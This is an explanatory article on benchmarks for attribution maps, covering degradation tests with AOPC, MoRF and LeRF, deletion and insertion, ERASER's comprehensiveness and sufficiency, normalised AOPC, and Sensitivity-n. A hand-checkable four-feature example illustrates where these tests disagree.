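# Benchmarks for comparing attribution methods: degradation, Sensitivity-n and ROAR, and where they disagree

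## What does a benchmark for attribution maps try to measure?

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, a number for how much it contributed to that output. When an image classifier makes a mistake, a developer can use these numbers to look for the cause, such as a background detail that the model should not have relied on. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, and the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the parts of the input in the same order.

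Benchmarks help people choose among attribution methods. Degradation tests remove input features in the order a method ranks them, by importance, and record how fast the model's output falls. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of features and checks whether the method's scores for them predict how much the output falls. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked features from a whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. None of these tests requires knowing the correct attributions, and they can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

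### Maps, target scores and removal

An attribution map is the list of numbers that an attribution method returns. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the map for one chosen output of a network with N input features. It consists of N contributions to that output, one per feature. For images, researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap with the same shape as the image, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it.

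The target score is the output that an attribution map explains. In a classifier it is usually the probability of one class or its logit, the raw number that the network computes for the class before converting the logits into probabilities. A photograph of a monkey holding a spoon has one map for "monkey" and another for "spoon", so a map means little unless its class is named. A test must also use the same class throughout. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, keep the class fixed when they evaluate the score at altered inputs, even though the model might then predict a different one.

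All three families of test remove features. Most models require a value for every input, so removing a pixel from an image classifier's input means replacing it with something else, called the fill value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and sorted them partly by their choice of fill value. Some set the missing features to zero, others to a default such as grey or the feature's mean. Others blur the region, fill it with samples from a generative model, or average the model's output over many values drawn from the data. These options don't all remove the same information. Blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, and the blurred image still depends on the pixels that were supposed to be removed. Papers often call the fill value a "baseline", but they also use that word for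 simple methods that a new method should beat.

### Why there is no answer key

For most models, nobody knows the correct attribution map. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced ROAR, that anyone who already knew what was important to the model would have no reason to estimate it. We can inspect a network's arithmetic, but no step in it calculates how much each pixel contributed to the output.

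This makes a strange-looking map hard to interpret. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, imagine a photograph of a locomotive for which the map highlights the rails. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network has learned to recognise trains by their tracks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, raise the same doubt about the isolated bright pixels scattered across many maps, which could be an artefact of the method or could accurately show how the network classifies. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between faults in the method, faults in the model and artefacts of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead.

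A benchmark for attribution maps tries to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Comparing maps with human judgments measures a different property, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to humans. For example, one can draw a box around the object in each image and compute how much of the attribution falls inside it, or compare the map with passages that human annotators highlighted, a common practice according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Smilkov and colleagues, lacking a ground truth, inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlights lay on the object. Researchers have formally defined faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, as Shanklin and colleagues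 show, but all of these definitions concern the model rather than the viewer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they reason, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human-made labels are also unsuitable, because they record what the model should have used, and an explanation of a wrong prediction has to be as accurate as an explanation of a right one. They give the example of an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

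The argument is persuasive for large trained networks, but its first step is too broad. Someone who writes a small model by hand understands it and can tell whether a map of it is right, which is why constructed examples are useful in this field. Agreement with human boxes is also some evidence, since Sundararajan and colleagues expect that for most objects the pixels on the object matter most. But they also show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the surrounding leaf receives attribution. A box around the insect would count that against the method even if the network used the leaf. Box tests are therefore least reliable when a model relies on something unexpected, which is when an explanation is most needed.

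Another weakness of visual inspection is that a map can follow the outline of a bird simply because the bird is in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps of common methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and depends on neither the model nor its training data.

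### The methods under comparison

Two of the methods that benchmark studies compare, occlusion and the Shapley value, measure how the target score changes when features are removed. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a fill value and records how far the score falls. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, starts from an input made up entirely of fill values, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the score. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. With d features there are d! orders (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d), so software has to approximate the Shapley value for images.

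Other methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the target score changes when one input feature changes slightly. The plain gradient map is the list of these rates. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's own value, which makes the map sharper but gives zero to every pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The resulting attributions add up to the difference in score between the actual input and the reference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

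A network computes gradients by working backwards from output to input, and some methods alter that backward pass. Guided backpropagation discards negative values whenever the signal passes back through a rectified linear unit, a component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target score and, at each layer, divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the input. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of this method is identical to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear components are rectified linear units. *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops at the last convolutional layer, where each position still corresponds to a region of the image, and uses the gradients flowing into that layer to produce a coarse map of important regions.

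The remaining methods add noise. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input with random noise on each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of the average. These last two give nearly the same map where the mean is near zero, because the average of squared numbers equals their variance plus the square of their mean. Schulz and colleagues' information-bottleneck attribution adds the noise inside the network. It searches for the largest amount of noise that each location in an intermediate layer can take while the network still predicts the class, and scores the location by how much information, in bits, must still pass through it.

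### Signs, controls and unfamiliar inputs

Many of these methods return negative numbers as well as positive ones, so a test that removes features in order needs a rule for ranking the negative ones. For the map (5, −4, 1), the order is first, third, second if the signs are kept, and first, second, third if the features are ranked by absolute value. The signed order separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, and Ancona and colleagues leave absolute gradient maps out of their comparison because absolute values lose that distinction. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient is a sign in favour of the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and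 a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.

Ranking a map by its signed or absolute values can change what an experiment finds. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting from the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed maps stopped correlating with the originals almost at once, while the absolute maps still resembled them and a viewer could still make out the bird. Squaring a map gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, and Hooker and colleagues found that this step alone moved the basic gradient methods from no better than a random ordering to slightly better. Later work has often followed them; *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) mainly reports squared maps. Readers therefore need to know which version the researchers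 ranked to interpret a benchmark result for "the gradient".

The random ordering in that comparison is a control ranking, an ordering of features that ignores the model. Raw scores on these tests are hard to interpret alone because removing pixels in any order will eventually damage a prediction. A random order shows how much damage comes from removal itself. Hooker and colleagues added a second control, the Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that ranks pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them. It is a more demanding check in one respect, because a method that merely traces outlines could beat a random order without beating the filter. They describe both controls as a lower bound that any attribution method should exceed. This is a reasonable expectation for a ranking computed from the model's weights, but it is not mathematically guaranteed.

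A photograph with half its pixels set to grey is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's output on it may change for reasons unrelated to the lost information. A control ranking can reveal this problem but can't fix it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to degradation tests in 2017. They thought the problem was smaller for linear models, which are too simple to have strange interactions when a feature is removed. For deep networks, it is serious enough that Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to address it.

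### A four-feature example

A model small enough to check by hand makes these ideas concrete. Suppose each data point has a binary label, 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and four binary features. The features x1 and x2 both always equal the label. The feature x3 matches the label 75% of the time and x4 matches it 60% of the time, independently of each other once the label is given. Two models compute a score for label 1:

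- Model A: 6·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3 + x4
- Model B: 6·x1 + 2·x3 + x4

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), on which both models score 9. The fill value is 0. If a map gives two features the same number, the one with the lower index comes first.

In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, so the two models give the same score on every input that occurs. Both score at least 6 when the label is 1 and at most 3 when it is 0, so a threshold between 3 and 6 classifies every example correctly. The models differ only on inputs that the data never contain. For example, changing x1 to 0 in (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, 1), on which A scores 9 and B scores 3.

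The occlusion map for A is (0, 0, 2, 1). Removing x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Removing x3 lowers the score from 9 to 7, and removing x4 lowers it to 8. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) argue that removing features one at a time can understate their importance. Their example is a very similar network with two inputs, in which setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged.

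The Shapley map gives each feature the average amount it adds to the score when we start from (0, 0, 0, 0) and switch the features on one by one, taken over all 24 possible orders. Whichever of x1 and x2 comes first adds 6, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 6 × 1/2 = 3. The features x3 and x4 always add 2 and 1, so the map is (3, 3, 2, 1). The standard formula, which gives the same result, weights each set S of features already switched on by |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, where |S| is the size of the set and d is the number of features, here 4. The feature x1 adds 6 when x2 is absent, so S is either empty (weight 1/4) or one of {x3}, {x4} and {x3, x4} (weight 1/12 each). These weights total 1/2, so x1 again receives 3.

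Both maps of A are correct. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature while all the others stay, and the Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders in which the features can be added. Sarpong and Commey use the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, to show that Integrated Gradients can give (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1) depending only on the reference input. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Integrated Gradients is also ambiguous on model A, for a different reason. At every point on the line from all zeros to all ones, x1 equals x2, so the maximum has no single gradient there. Software returns (3, 3, 2, 1) if it splits the gradient evenly and (6, 0, 2, 1) if it assigns it all to the first input.

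With Model B, by contrast, we can say what is wrong with a bad map. B is a plain sum, so each feature changes the score by the same amount whatever else is present. Occlusion, the Shapley value, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients therefore all return (6, 0, 2, 1), the true map. The false map, (6, 5, 2, 1), gives 5 to x2, which does not appear in the formula. This violates an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that a variable must receive zero if the function does not depend on it. Yet the false map is more plausible to someone who knows the data but not the formula. They would expect x2 to matter because it perfectly indicates the label, and would probably fault the true map for leaving it out.

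| Model | Map | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum | Order, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | x3, x4, x1, x2 |
| A | Shapley | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| B | True | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | x1, x3, x4, x2 |
| B | False | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |

The Shapley map of A and the false map of B rank the features in the same order. Sorting the features by how often they match the label, without using either model, also gives that order. A test that uses only the order of the features cannot distinguish these three.

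Which map counts as "true" also depends on the fill value. Covert and colleagues argue for removing a feature by averaging the score over the values it could take given the features that remain. With x1 hidden and x2 visible, x1 can only equal x2, so hiding x1 alone does not change model B's score. x1 and x2 are then interchangeable, the Shapley maps of A and B coincide, and x2 receives as much credit as x1 even though model B never uses x2. That is a defensible description of which features carry information about the score. Filling with zero instead tests what the formula does with its inputs, and the correct map for that is (6, 0, 2, 1).

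## How do degradation tests score an attribution map?

Degradation tests assume that if a map ranks features correctly by importance, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly ruin the prediction. For an image classifier, the test works as follows.

1. Choose an image and a class, compute the attribution map and record the target score.
2. Divide the image into pixels or small square tiles and rank them by attribution. A tile's attribution is usually the sum over its pixels.
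3. Replace the top-ranked tile with the fill value, run the model on the altered image and record the new score.
4. Replace the next tile as well, run the model again, and continue for a fixed number of steps or until no tiles remain.
5. Repeat for many images and average the scores at each step.

Plotting the average score against the number of removed tiles gives a perturbation curve. The faster the curve falls, the better the map. The model stays the same throughout, unlike in ROAR.

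### The area over the perturbation curve

The procedure grew out of pixel flipping, a test in the 2015 paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. The images in that test had pixels with only two possible values, so removing a pixel meant switching it to the other value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. They called the order of removal "most relevant first", or MoRF, and summarised the curve with one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If s(k) is the target score after k removals and the test stops after L of them, then for one image

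AOPC = [(s(0) − s(0)) + (s(0) − s(1)) + … + (s(0) − s(L))] / (L + 1)

The AOPC of a method is the mean fall in the target score over the steps, counting the untouched image as step zero, averaged over all images. A higher AOPC is better. Some later papers leave out step zero, where the fall is always 0, and divide by L instead of L + 1. This multiplies every AOPC by the same factor, so it doesn't change which map scores highest.

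Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into regions of 9×9 pixels and removed regions by filling them with uniform random noise. They chose noise so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They removed the first 100 regions, which cover 15.7% of the image, and repeated the test ten times to even out the effect of the noise. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places.

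The experiment compared maps from gradient sensitivity, deconvolution and relevance propagation with a random order. Gradient sensitivity is the size of the gradient at each pixel, combined over the three colour channels. Deconvolution sends the output signal back through the network and keeps only its positive part at each rectified linear unit. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then gradient sensitivity, which fell below the random order on SUN397. The classifier used on SUN397 had been trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are unreliable on photographs unlike the training data. On MIT Places, the same classifier's gradient maps beat the random order, at least in the first steps.

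All five researchers had also co-written the paper on relevance propagation, so their test may have favoured that method. They argue that it did not, because the test assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and does not use relevance propagation's rule for dividing up the score. Their argument is reasonable, but a comparison by another team would be stronger evidence.

The size of the regions also affects the ranking. *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned* (2017), the journal version of the paper, repeated the experiment with regions from 1×1 to 19×19 pixels. Relevance propagation ranked first at every size, but deconvolution beat gradient sensitivity only at 9×9 and 19×19. The filters in these networks were 11 pixels wide, and deconvolution maps contain many patterns that resemble the filters. Removing a region about as large as a filter eliminates the filter's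 response, while removing a single pixel barely changes it.

A later variant, IROF ("iterative removal of features"), removes whole segments of the image, such as a patch of uniform colour. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that a method could score very well when single pixels are removed, by finding the few that disturb the network most, but poorly when segments are removed. A method that finds the right regions but not the right pixels could do the opposite.

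### The four-feature example

The two small models from the first section show what AOPC measures. Model A computes 6·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3 + x4, and model B computes 6·x1 + 2·x3 + x4.

| Model | Map | Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 removals | AOPC after 1 removal | AOPC after 4 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Occlusion | x3, x4, x1, x2 | 9, 7, 6, 6, 0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| A | Shapley | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 9, 9, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
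| B | True | x1, x3, x4, x2 | 9, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| B | False | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 9, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The falls for the occlusion map on model A are 0, 2, 3, 3 and 9, which average 17/5 = 3.4. For the Shapley map they are 0, 0, 6, 8 and 9, which average 23/5 = 4.6.

On model A, which map does better depends on how many features the test removes. After one removal, the occlusion map is ahead because it starts with the feature whose removal alone lowers the score most. The Shapley map starts with x1, and removing x1 changes nothing while x2 is still present. Removing x2 next lowers the score by 6, and the Shapley map stays ahead from then on. The average AOPC over all 24 possible removal orders is 3.5, so the occlusion map's AOPC is slightly below that of a random order, even though every number in the map is correct.

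Ancona and colleagues saw this happen with real images. Removing pixels in the order given by single-pixel occlusion changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order given by Integrated Gradients changed it more. They concluded that occlusion better explains each feature in isolation, and Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of several features together. The number of removal steps therefore affects which of these two abilities the test measures. Gevaert and colleagues, following Samek and colleagues, remove at most about 15% of the pixels, but they do so to limit out-of-distribution effects.

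On model B, the test correctly scores the true map above the false one over four removals, 6.4 to 5.8, because the false map ranks x2 second and x2 has no effect on the model's output. After one removal, the two maps tie at 3.0 because both rank x1 first. AOPC also depends only on the order of the features, so the map (9, 6, 8, 7) would score 6.4 too, even though it gives the irrelevant x2 a value of 6.

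### Removing the least relevant features first

Neural networks are sensitive to subtle changes in their input, so replacing a tile can disrupt the output even if the tile contained nothing useful. Under MoRF alone, a map that ranks such tiles first gets a high AOPC without showing what the network relied on.

Schulz and colleagues, following a suggestion by Ancona and colleagues, therefore also ran the test in the opposite direction, removing the least relevant tiles first (LeRF). A good map keeps the score high for as long as possible, because the tiles the network needs are removed last. If a map ranks disruptive tiles above informative ones, LeRF removes the informative ones early and the score falls.

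To combine the two directions, Schulz and colleagues first rescaled the network's output. If p is the probability of the class on an altered image, the rescaled score is (p − b)/(t − b), where t is the network's average top probability on intact images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones. A score of 1 corresponds to the original performance and 0 to full degradation. They then took the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. A random order gives 0 on average, because its expected curve is the same in both directions.

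They ran the test on the ImageNet validation images with two widely used classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, replacing tiles with a constant value. These are the results for 8×8 tiles:

| Map | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 patches | 0.162 | 0.267 |
| Saliency | 0.287 | 0.326 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 |
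| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.460 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| Per-sample bottleneck | 0.573 | 0.581 |

The per-sample bottleneck, a version of their own method, fits the noise separately to each image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. With 14×14 tiles on ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.577, slightly above the per-sample bottleneck's 0.573.

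The gap between the gradient (0.002) and saliency (0.287) is surprisingly large for two maps computed from the same gradients. Saliency maps traditionally use the gradient's absolute value. The gradient map keeps the sign, so positive and negative values largely cancel when summed within a tile, which probably leaves the tiles ranked almost at random. The near-zero score may therefore reflect how the researchers combined pixels into tiles more than the information in the gradient.

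Occlusion with 8×8 patches also does badly, perhaps because neighbouring patches of a photograph are often redundant, as x1 and x2 are in model A. On model A, the occlusion map's LeRF order is x2, x1, x4, x3, which gives scores of 9, 9, 3, 2 and 0. The average fall is 4.4, compared with 3.4 for MoRF, so the area between the curves is 3.4 − 4.4 = −1.0, which is worse than random. The area for the Shapley map is 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4. On model B, the area is 3.8 for the true map and 2.6 for the false map, so including LeRF doubles the gap between them from 0.6 to 1.2.

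There are two reasons to be cautious about the high scores in the table. First, Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their own method, the bottleneck, by searching for the best degradation score, but used the original authors' recommended settings for the others. When they put ten times their preferred weight on restricting information, the bottleneck scored 0.534 on ResNet-50, about the same as Grad-CAM. Second, guided backpropagation beat Integrated Gradients on both classifiers, although its maps stayed similar even after Schulz and colleagues had randomised a large part of the network, which led them to conclude that it does not explain the prediction faithfully. A map can apparently do well on this test by marking visually important parts of the image, even if it depends little on the weights in the later layers.

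Relevance propagation, which they could run only on VGG-16, scored 0.471 with its most common settings, well above saliency's 0.326. So a different team, using different networks and a different fill value, also found that relevance propagation scored better than gradient sensitivity.

### Deletion and insertion

Many papers on image models report a pair of scores called deletion and insertion. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both in *RISE*, along with an attribution method of the same name. The method covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that left it visible.

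Deletion is MoRF removal. At each step, the test sets the next group of most important pixels to zero and records the probability of the class, until no pixels are left. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. AOPC over a full removal contains the same information, because it is the original score minus the average remaining score. On model A, the average remaining score is 9 − 3.4 = 5.6 for the occlusion map and 9 − 4.6 = 4.4 for the Shapley map.

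Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better, since a good map should let the network recognise the object from a few pixels.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled in missing pixels differently for each test. They started insertion from a blurred image to reduce sharp edges, because an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant, because a good classifier can use the surroundings to fill in the detail lost when a small region is blurred. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the two scores differ in the fill as well as the direction of the test.

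Apart from the fill value, insertion is LeRF removal in reverse. Gevaert and colleagues note that inserting the k most important pixels gives the same image as removing all the others. If both tests use the same fill value and run to the end, they evaluate the same images in opposite orders. If a researcher stops early, the tests cover different parts of the map, because the first 15% of an insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels while the first 15% of a LeRF test removes the lowest-ranked ones.

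Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet, and deletion and insertion ranked them in the same order on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. RISE came first, with a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 on ResNet-50. LIME, which removes random segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, came second. Grad-CAM came third, with 0.123 and 0.677, and sliding-window occlusion came last.

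Deletion and insertion do not always agree. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions, because the model's score then drops at once. Insertion favours maps that spread their attribution more widely, because each step then adds some useful secondary information. The paper introduces a method that scores the patches of a grid. Making the grid finer improved its deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. These preferences would explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth, led on insertion in the paper's comparison while the new method led on deletion.

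Both tests track the probability of a single class, which may hardly change even when another class becomes more probable. Gevaert and colleagues therefore add a measure that counts how many of the most important pixels one must remove before the predicted class changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work with text use the same two directions of removal under different names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call a selected set of words a rationale. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class given the whole text x, and r is the rationale, then

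Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is lower, because a low score means that the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction.

An attribution map gives every word a number, so the evaluator must decide how many of the top words form the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results, and they also call this average AOPC. Removing the top words is MoRF removal. Sufficiency keeps only the top words, which means removing all the less relevant ones, so it evaluates points on the LeRF curve.

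Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank maps differently because a feature may be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it. For model A, we can use the score in place of a probability and the top feature of each map as the rationale. The occlusion map selects x3. Removing x3 lowers the score by 2, and keeping only x3 leaves 2 of the 9 points, so comprehensiveness is 2 and sufficiency is 7. The Shapley map selects x1. Removing x1 changes nothing, but keeping only x1 leaves 6 points, so comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 3. The occlusion map therefore does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove in general that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

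Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree in practice. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared the gradient with attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word. The gradient had better comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129), while attention had better sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better). Both beat a random order, which scored 0.058 on comprehensiveness and 0.330 on sufficiency. On e-SNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, attention was slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore mislead readers about whether attention weights were informative at all.

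Some differences between methods are large enough for both measures to agree. LIME scored best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. On one of them, MultiRC, its sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was on average more confident when given only LIME's top words than when given the whole text.

### Why AOPC is hard to compare across models

Besides comparing maps for a single model, researchers use AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain than another, for example after a new training method. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models. They argue that such comparisons can mislead because each model has its own highest and lowest possible AOPC.

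They show this with two sums of four binary features:

- f1 = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4
- f2 = 0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

Both f1 and f2 output 1 when every feature is 1, and the correct map for each is its list of weights. Removing features in the correct order gives cumulative falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for f1, an average of 0.75 (Edin and colleagues leave out step zero). For f2, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both maps are perfect, but f2 gets the higher AOPC because it concentrates its weight on one feature.

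The way a model combines its features also affects the score. Edin and colleagues built one model that needs at least one feature from each of two pairs and another that needs both features of each pair. The highest possible AOPC for the first model was 0.6 and the lowest possible for the second was 0.65, so any map of the second model would score higher than every map of the first.

The highest possible AOPC also differs between trained networks. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal on short Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses to find each model's limits. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible result for the RoBERTa model but a poor one for the BERT model.

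Their remedy is to rescale the score between the limits for the particular model and input:

Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

On model A, the best order scores 4.6 and the worst (x1, x4, x3, x2) scores 2.6. On model B, the best and worst scores are 6.4 and 2.6. Before normalising, the false map of B (5.8) appears better than the Shapley map of A (4.6). After normalising, the false map scores (5.8 − 2.6)/3.8 = 0.84, while the Shapley map of A and the true map of B both score 1.0.

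Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders of an input's N features, which is feasible only for very short texts. In practice, a beam search approximates the limits by building the orders one feature at a time and keeping only the most promising few at each step. Edin and colleagues found that keeping five was enough on most datasets, but the AG-News news articles required 1,000. When it kept five, the search took about ten minutes for one 512-token text on a high-end graphics processor.

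Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and measured how far normalising changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means no change. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, the correlation was only 0.25 for the ranking of models but 0.90 for the ranking of methods. The difference was smaller in other cases, and for sufficiency on one dataset the ranking of models did not change at all. On a single input, normalising can never change which of two maps scores better, because it rescales both by the same amounts. The ranking of methods can shift a little only because normalising changes the weight of each input in the average. They recommend normalising whenever a study compares models or interprets a score in absolute terms, and consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model.

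Normalising also did not make the models equal. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model but only 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates the simplifying assumptions behind these methods, such as that features act independently. The upper limit may also be a less suitable target for some models than for others, because the search for it accepts whatever order damages the score most, including orders that merely disrupt the network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the removal order can be optimised directly for the largest change in the prediction, and that the resulting orders stray from the aim of reflecting how the model behaves. Even in model A, where nothing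 disruptive happens, the occlusion map is correct but gets a normalised AOPC of only (3.4 − 2.6)/2 = 0.4.

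## What does Sensitivity-n ask that degradation does not?

The idea for Sensitivity-n came from the MoRF test on a handwritten zero in which Ancona and colleagues saw Integrated Gradients overtake occlusion after about 20 removals. Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space inside the digit, while single-pixel occlusion did not. People might prefer the Integrated Gradients map because it is less scattered and an empty centre suggests a zero. Occlusion probably lost its early lead because many pixels inside the zero provide the same evidence. Changing one of them hardly affects the score while the others are intact, but changing several together lowers it, as with features x1 and x2 in model A. A MoRF curve mixes these two effects because it starts with one missing pixel and ends with hundreds. It also tests only the sets of pixels that the map ranks first. Sensitivity-n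 tests each set size separately, on sets that do not depend on the map, and uses the attribution values as well as their order.

### The exact property

An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the attributions in S = s(x) − s(x with the features in S set to 0)

where s is the target score. Sensitivity-1 means that each feature's attribution equals the fall in score when that feature alone is missing, which is how occlusion defines its attributions. If n equals N, the total number of features, only one set exists and the equation is the completeness property, so Sensitivity-n extends completeness from the whole input to its parts. On model A, the Shapley map is complete, because its attributions add up to 9, but it fails Sensitivity-1. The occlusion map satisfies Sensitivity-1 but adds up to only 3.

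Ancona and colleagues studied five methods: occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. They proved that all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

If the model is linear, the equation holds for every set of features. The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so removing a set subtracts exactly its terms from the score, and all five methods return those terms as the attributions.

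No attribution map can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 on Model A. Sensitivity-1 requires attributions of 0 for both x1 and x2, because removing either one alone does not change the score. Sensitivity-2 requires the same two attributions to add up to 6, because removing both lowers the score by 6. A map has only N numbers, but N features form 2^N − 1 non-empty sets, and once features interact, N numbers cannot account for the effect of removing each set.

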